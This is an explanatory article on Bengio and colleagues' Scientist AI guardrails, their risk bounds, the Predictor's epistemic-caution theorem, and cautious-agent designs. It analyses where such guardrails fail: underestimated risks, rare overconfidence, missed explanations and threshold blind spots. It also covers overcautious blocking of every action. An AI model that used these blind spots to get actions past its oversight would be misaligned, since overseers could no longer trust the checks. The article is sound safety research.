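| Average over all the explanations | No deaths at low limits, frequent deaths at higher ones, and generally less reward than with the true risk |
| Bound for independent data | Few deaths and little reward |
| Bound for dependent data, α near 0 | Few deaths and little reward, even at higher limits |
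| Bound for dependent data, middling α | Similar to the average, sometimes better and sometimes worse |
| Bound for dependent data, α near 1 | Frequent deaths, with more reward up to a point |

Even the guardrail that used the true risk allowed many deaths at a limit of 10%, because small risks add up over repeated pulls. For example, it would permit an arm with a mean reward of 2, and 25 pulls of that arm carry about a 35% chance of an explosion.

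The last row shows the effect of committing to one explanation, because when α is above one half, only the likeliest explanation can stay on the shortlist. The guardrail then rarely rejected anything, and at a limit of 10% the agent died early so often that its total reward began to fall.

At the other extreme, the bound can stop the agent before it has learned anything. With a limit of 10% and an α small enough to keep all 1,024 explanations, the set includes the explanation that every feature counts, so before the first pull the guardrail rejects any arm with more than two features on. In about 57% of episodes, this rules out every arm, and the episode ends with no reward. Averaging over the explanations instead would allow arms with up to four features on and end only about 1% of episodes at this stage.

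The test suited averaging because Bengio and colleagues drew the hidden list from the same distribution that the agent used as its prior, so the averaged risks were calibrated. The bound gave extra protection in episodes where the agent gave little weight to the true list, but it reduced reward in the others.

A higher α reduces that drawback, but the bound can then be less cautious than the average. Suppose one explanation has a weight of 50% and predicts no harm, while 50 others have a weight of 1% each and predict a 50% risk. The averaged risk is 25%. With α at 10%, none of the 50 stays on the shortlist, and the bound is zero. In the experiment, when an arm's true risk was 50%, the bound with a large α usually underestimated it.

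The guarantee also probably didn't cover the intermediate settings of α. With 1,024 equally likely explanations, 95% confidence requires an α below about 1 in 20,000, and the theorem gives no guarantee when α is above 1 in 1,024. The bound overestimated the risk much more often than the theorem guarantees, but mostly for the less dangerous arms. The choice between the average and the bound therefore depends on how bad a death is compared with a lost reward, and the experiment did not assign a value to either.

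### Epistemic caution in the 2026 Predictor

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, by Bengio and colleagues, sets out the Scientist AI idea more formally. A network called the Predictor estimates the probability that one statement is true given others, and it is trained to match the exact average over all the explanations. The training data separate facts from claims. If a supplier writes that a solvent is safe, the data include as a fact only that the supplier wrote this, and the Predictor has to estimate whether the solvent is safe. A second component, the Explainer, samples statements that might help to answer a question, and the Predictor can average over the possibilities that they are true or false.

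The paper defines a failure of epistemic caution as confidence that the exact average does not support. It uses a level ρ (rho) between 0 and 1. The Predictor fails on a question if it gives a probability

- below ρ/2 when the exact average is above ρ, or
- above 1 − ρ/2 when the exact average is below 1 − ρ.

At a level of 10%, the Predictor fails if it gives the hotter run a risk of 0.1%, because 0.1% is below 5% and the exact average, 25%, is above 10%. An estimate of 6% would pass at this level but fail at 20%. A Predictor is epistemically cautious if, at every level, the share of questions it fails on shrinks towards zero as training continues.

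Bengio and colleagues prove that their Predictor has this property, but the proof relies heavily on the assumption that the Predictor's answers converge on the exact average for nearly all the questions people will ask it. A failure requires a gap of more than ρ/2 between the answer and the average, so if gaps that large become rare, failures must too. The assumption may be reasonable with enough computing power, but the paper does not test it on a trained system.

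The result also concerns only the share of questions on which the Predictor is overconfident, so a well-trained Predictor can still be badly overconfident on rare questions. If it failed on one question in 10,000 and the guardrail checked a million actions, about 100 of the checks would be unreliable. And since the Predictor's target is the average over explanations rather than the truth, it could match that average perfectly and still be wrong because of a bad prior or too little data.

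The guardrail in this paper blocks an output if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a set threshold, compared with giving no answer. The odds are the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm, and the log-odds are their logarithm. Raising a risk from 0.001% to 0.01% multiplies the odds by ten, and so does raising it from 9% to about 50%. With a single threshold, the guardrail therefore blocks both increases or allows both, although the second adds thousands of times as much expected harm.

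The paper's main theorem puts an upper limit of C × R on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor. A Predictor is dangerous if it would still raise the risk of a specified harm too much with the guardrail in place. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of training error before training starts, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply such a share.

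Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny for harms that need many coordinated mistakes. They imagine a chatbot that could seriously damage its users' mental health only if the guardrail wrongly approved 100 messages to each of 100 people. If each error had a 1% chance and the errors were independent, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10^(−20,000). They stress that this is only an illustration and that the theorem does not assume independence. Errors with a common cause would be far more likely to occur together, like the leaks in the 25 tanks. If one Predictor in a million had a misunderstanding that caused all 10,000 errors, the chance of all 10,000 would be one in a million.

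Nobody can calculate C or R directly. Bengio and colleagues suggest that researchers could train many Predictors and search for dangerous ones, which could show that R is too large but could not prove that it is small. They leave measurements of epistemic caution to future work. The theorem also excludes harm from errors caused by too little data or computing power. Such errors account for most of the overconfidence in the reactor case, where one wrong approval would be enough to burst the vessel.

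### A true explanation with a tiny prior

The cautious bounds and the Predictor's accuracy both depend on the true explanation being on the list. Bengio and colleagues reply that their list includes every causal model that someone could write in ordinary language, mathematics or computer code. It would therefore include every known scientific theory, each with a prior above zero.

A positive prior may still be too small to be useful. If an explanation's prior halves with each extra bit of length and the true explanation is 20 bits long, its prior is about one in a million. For 95% confidence, α must then be below about 1 in 21 million, so the shortlist may include explanations that hardly anyone would take seriously. A realistic model of the world would need far more than 20 bits, and each extra bit halves α. Averaging handles long explanations better, as Solomonoff's bound shows.

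Requiring a countable list is a further restriction. A reactor's threshold could be any temperature in a range, and no countable list can include them all. Rounding to a thousandth of a degree makes the list countable, but it then probably omits the exact threshold. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an online note on the theorems, calls these two requirements "the frontier" of the approach.

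Bengio and colleagues say they can adapt their first result to a list of explanations that omits the true one, but the bound then covers only the risk that the explanations closest to the truth predict. An explanation can be the closest overall because it predicts everyday events well, and still be wrong about a rare disaster. They hope to develop bounds that need only partial explanations, like the stories people tell before a risky decision about what could go wrong.

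### What sampling can miss

Exact averaging over such a broad list is impossible, so any real guardrail would have to approximate it. Bengio and colleagues compare training the sampler to searching for all the world's mountains with only an altimeter. The searcher can guess where the next peak might be from the pattern of earlier ones, but may miss an entire range. They suggest giving the system every theory scientists have already proposed, so that it at least wouldn't overlook known ideas.

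Even a perfect sampler can miss an explanation if it takes too few samples. In the cleaning solvent example, the harmful explanation B had a weight of 10%. With ten samples, the sampler would miss B about 35% of the time, and the guardrail would then estimate the risk of a leak at one in a million instead of 2%. With 50 samples, the chance of missing B falls to about 0.5%.

Searching deliberately for harmful explanations would be more efficient. If the system sampled explanations in proportion to weight times probability of harm, it would draw B more than 99.99% of the time, and would then have to correct for this when calculating the average. The first cautious bound requires only the explanation with the largest product of weight and probability of harm, and Bengio and colleagues suggest a similar learned search to find it. The shortlist in the second bound is much harder to approximate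 than the weights.

Bengio and colleagues recommend a safety margin for the errors that remain. If the Predictor's estimates are within half a percentage point of the exact average and the limit is 1%, the guardrail should allow only actions with an estimated risk below 0.5%. This margin is sound as long as the size of the error is known. The error would be hardest to measure for unfamiliar actions, because there are few outcomes to check the estimates against.

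### When caution blocks every action

If the list of explanations is long enough, almost any action will be harmful according to at least one of them. Bengio and colleagues describe this as an open problem, because simple explanations that fit even a very large dataset might treat harmless actions as dangerous.

Comparing each action with doing nothing helps avoid blocking actions for risks they don't add. If an explanation predicts a 30% chance of a blackout whether or not the agent acts, that prediction is no reason to block the action. The 2026 guardrail makes this comparison, but Bengio and colleagues assume that giving no answer is the safe default. They accept that cases where inaction is risky need a separate analysis.

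A cautious agent must sometimes forgo useful actions. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) studies an agent that can either act or abstain at each step, when losses have no limit. If the agent explores without considering how unfamiliar its situation is, its expected regret (its shortfall compared with the best possible policy) can be infinite. But if every situation is very different from anything the agent knows, it has no safe way to explore, and its best policy is to abstain every time.

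A mentor can provide information that the agent could not safely collect alone. Bengio and colleagues suggest having a mentor demonstrate harmless behaviour. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) develops a related idea. The real rewards in its model lie between 0 and 1, but the agent also thinks it could receive a very large negative reward, −L. Once the agent has earned high rewards for a while, a new scheme could improve its rewards only slightly but might bring that large loss.

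Suppose familiar actions earn 0.9, a new scheme would earn 1 if it worked, and L, the loss from a disaster, is 999. The scheme is worth trying only if the chance of disaster is below 0.1 ÷ 1,000, or 1 in 10,000. The agent hands control to the mentor whenever the value it expects falls below a fixed level. Ebtekar and Cohen prove guarantees about the agent's regret and safety, but they leave for future work any version that a computer could run. Their method also needs a mentor who is safe and available when the agent hands over control.
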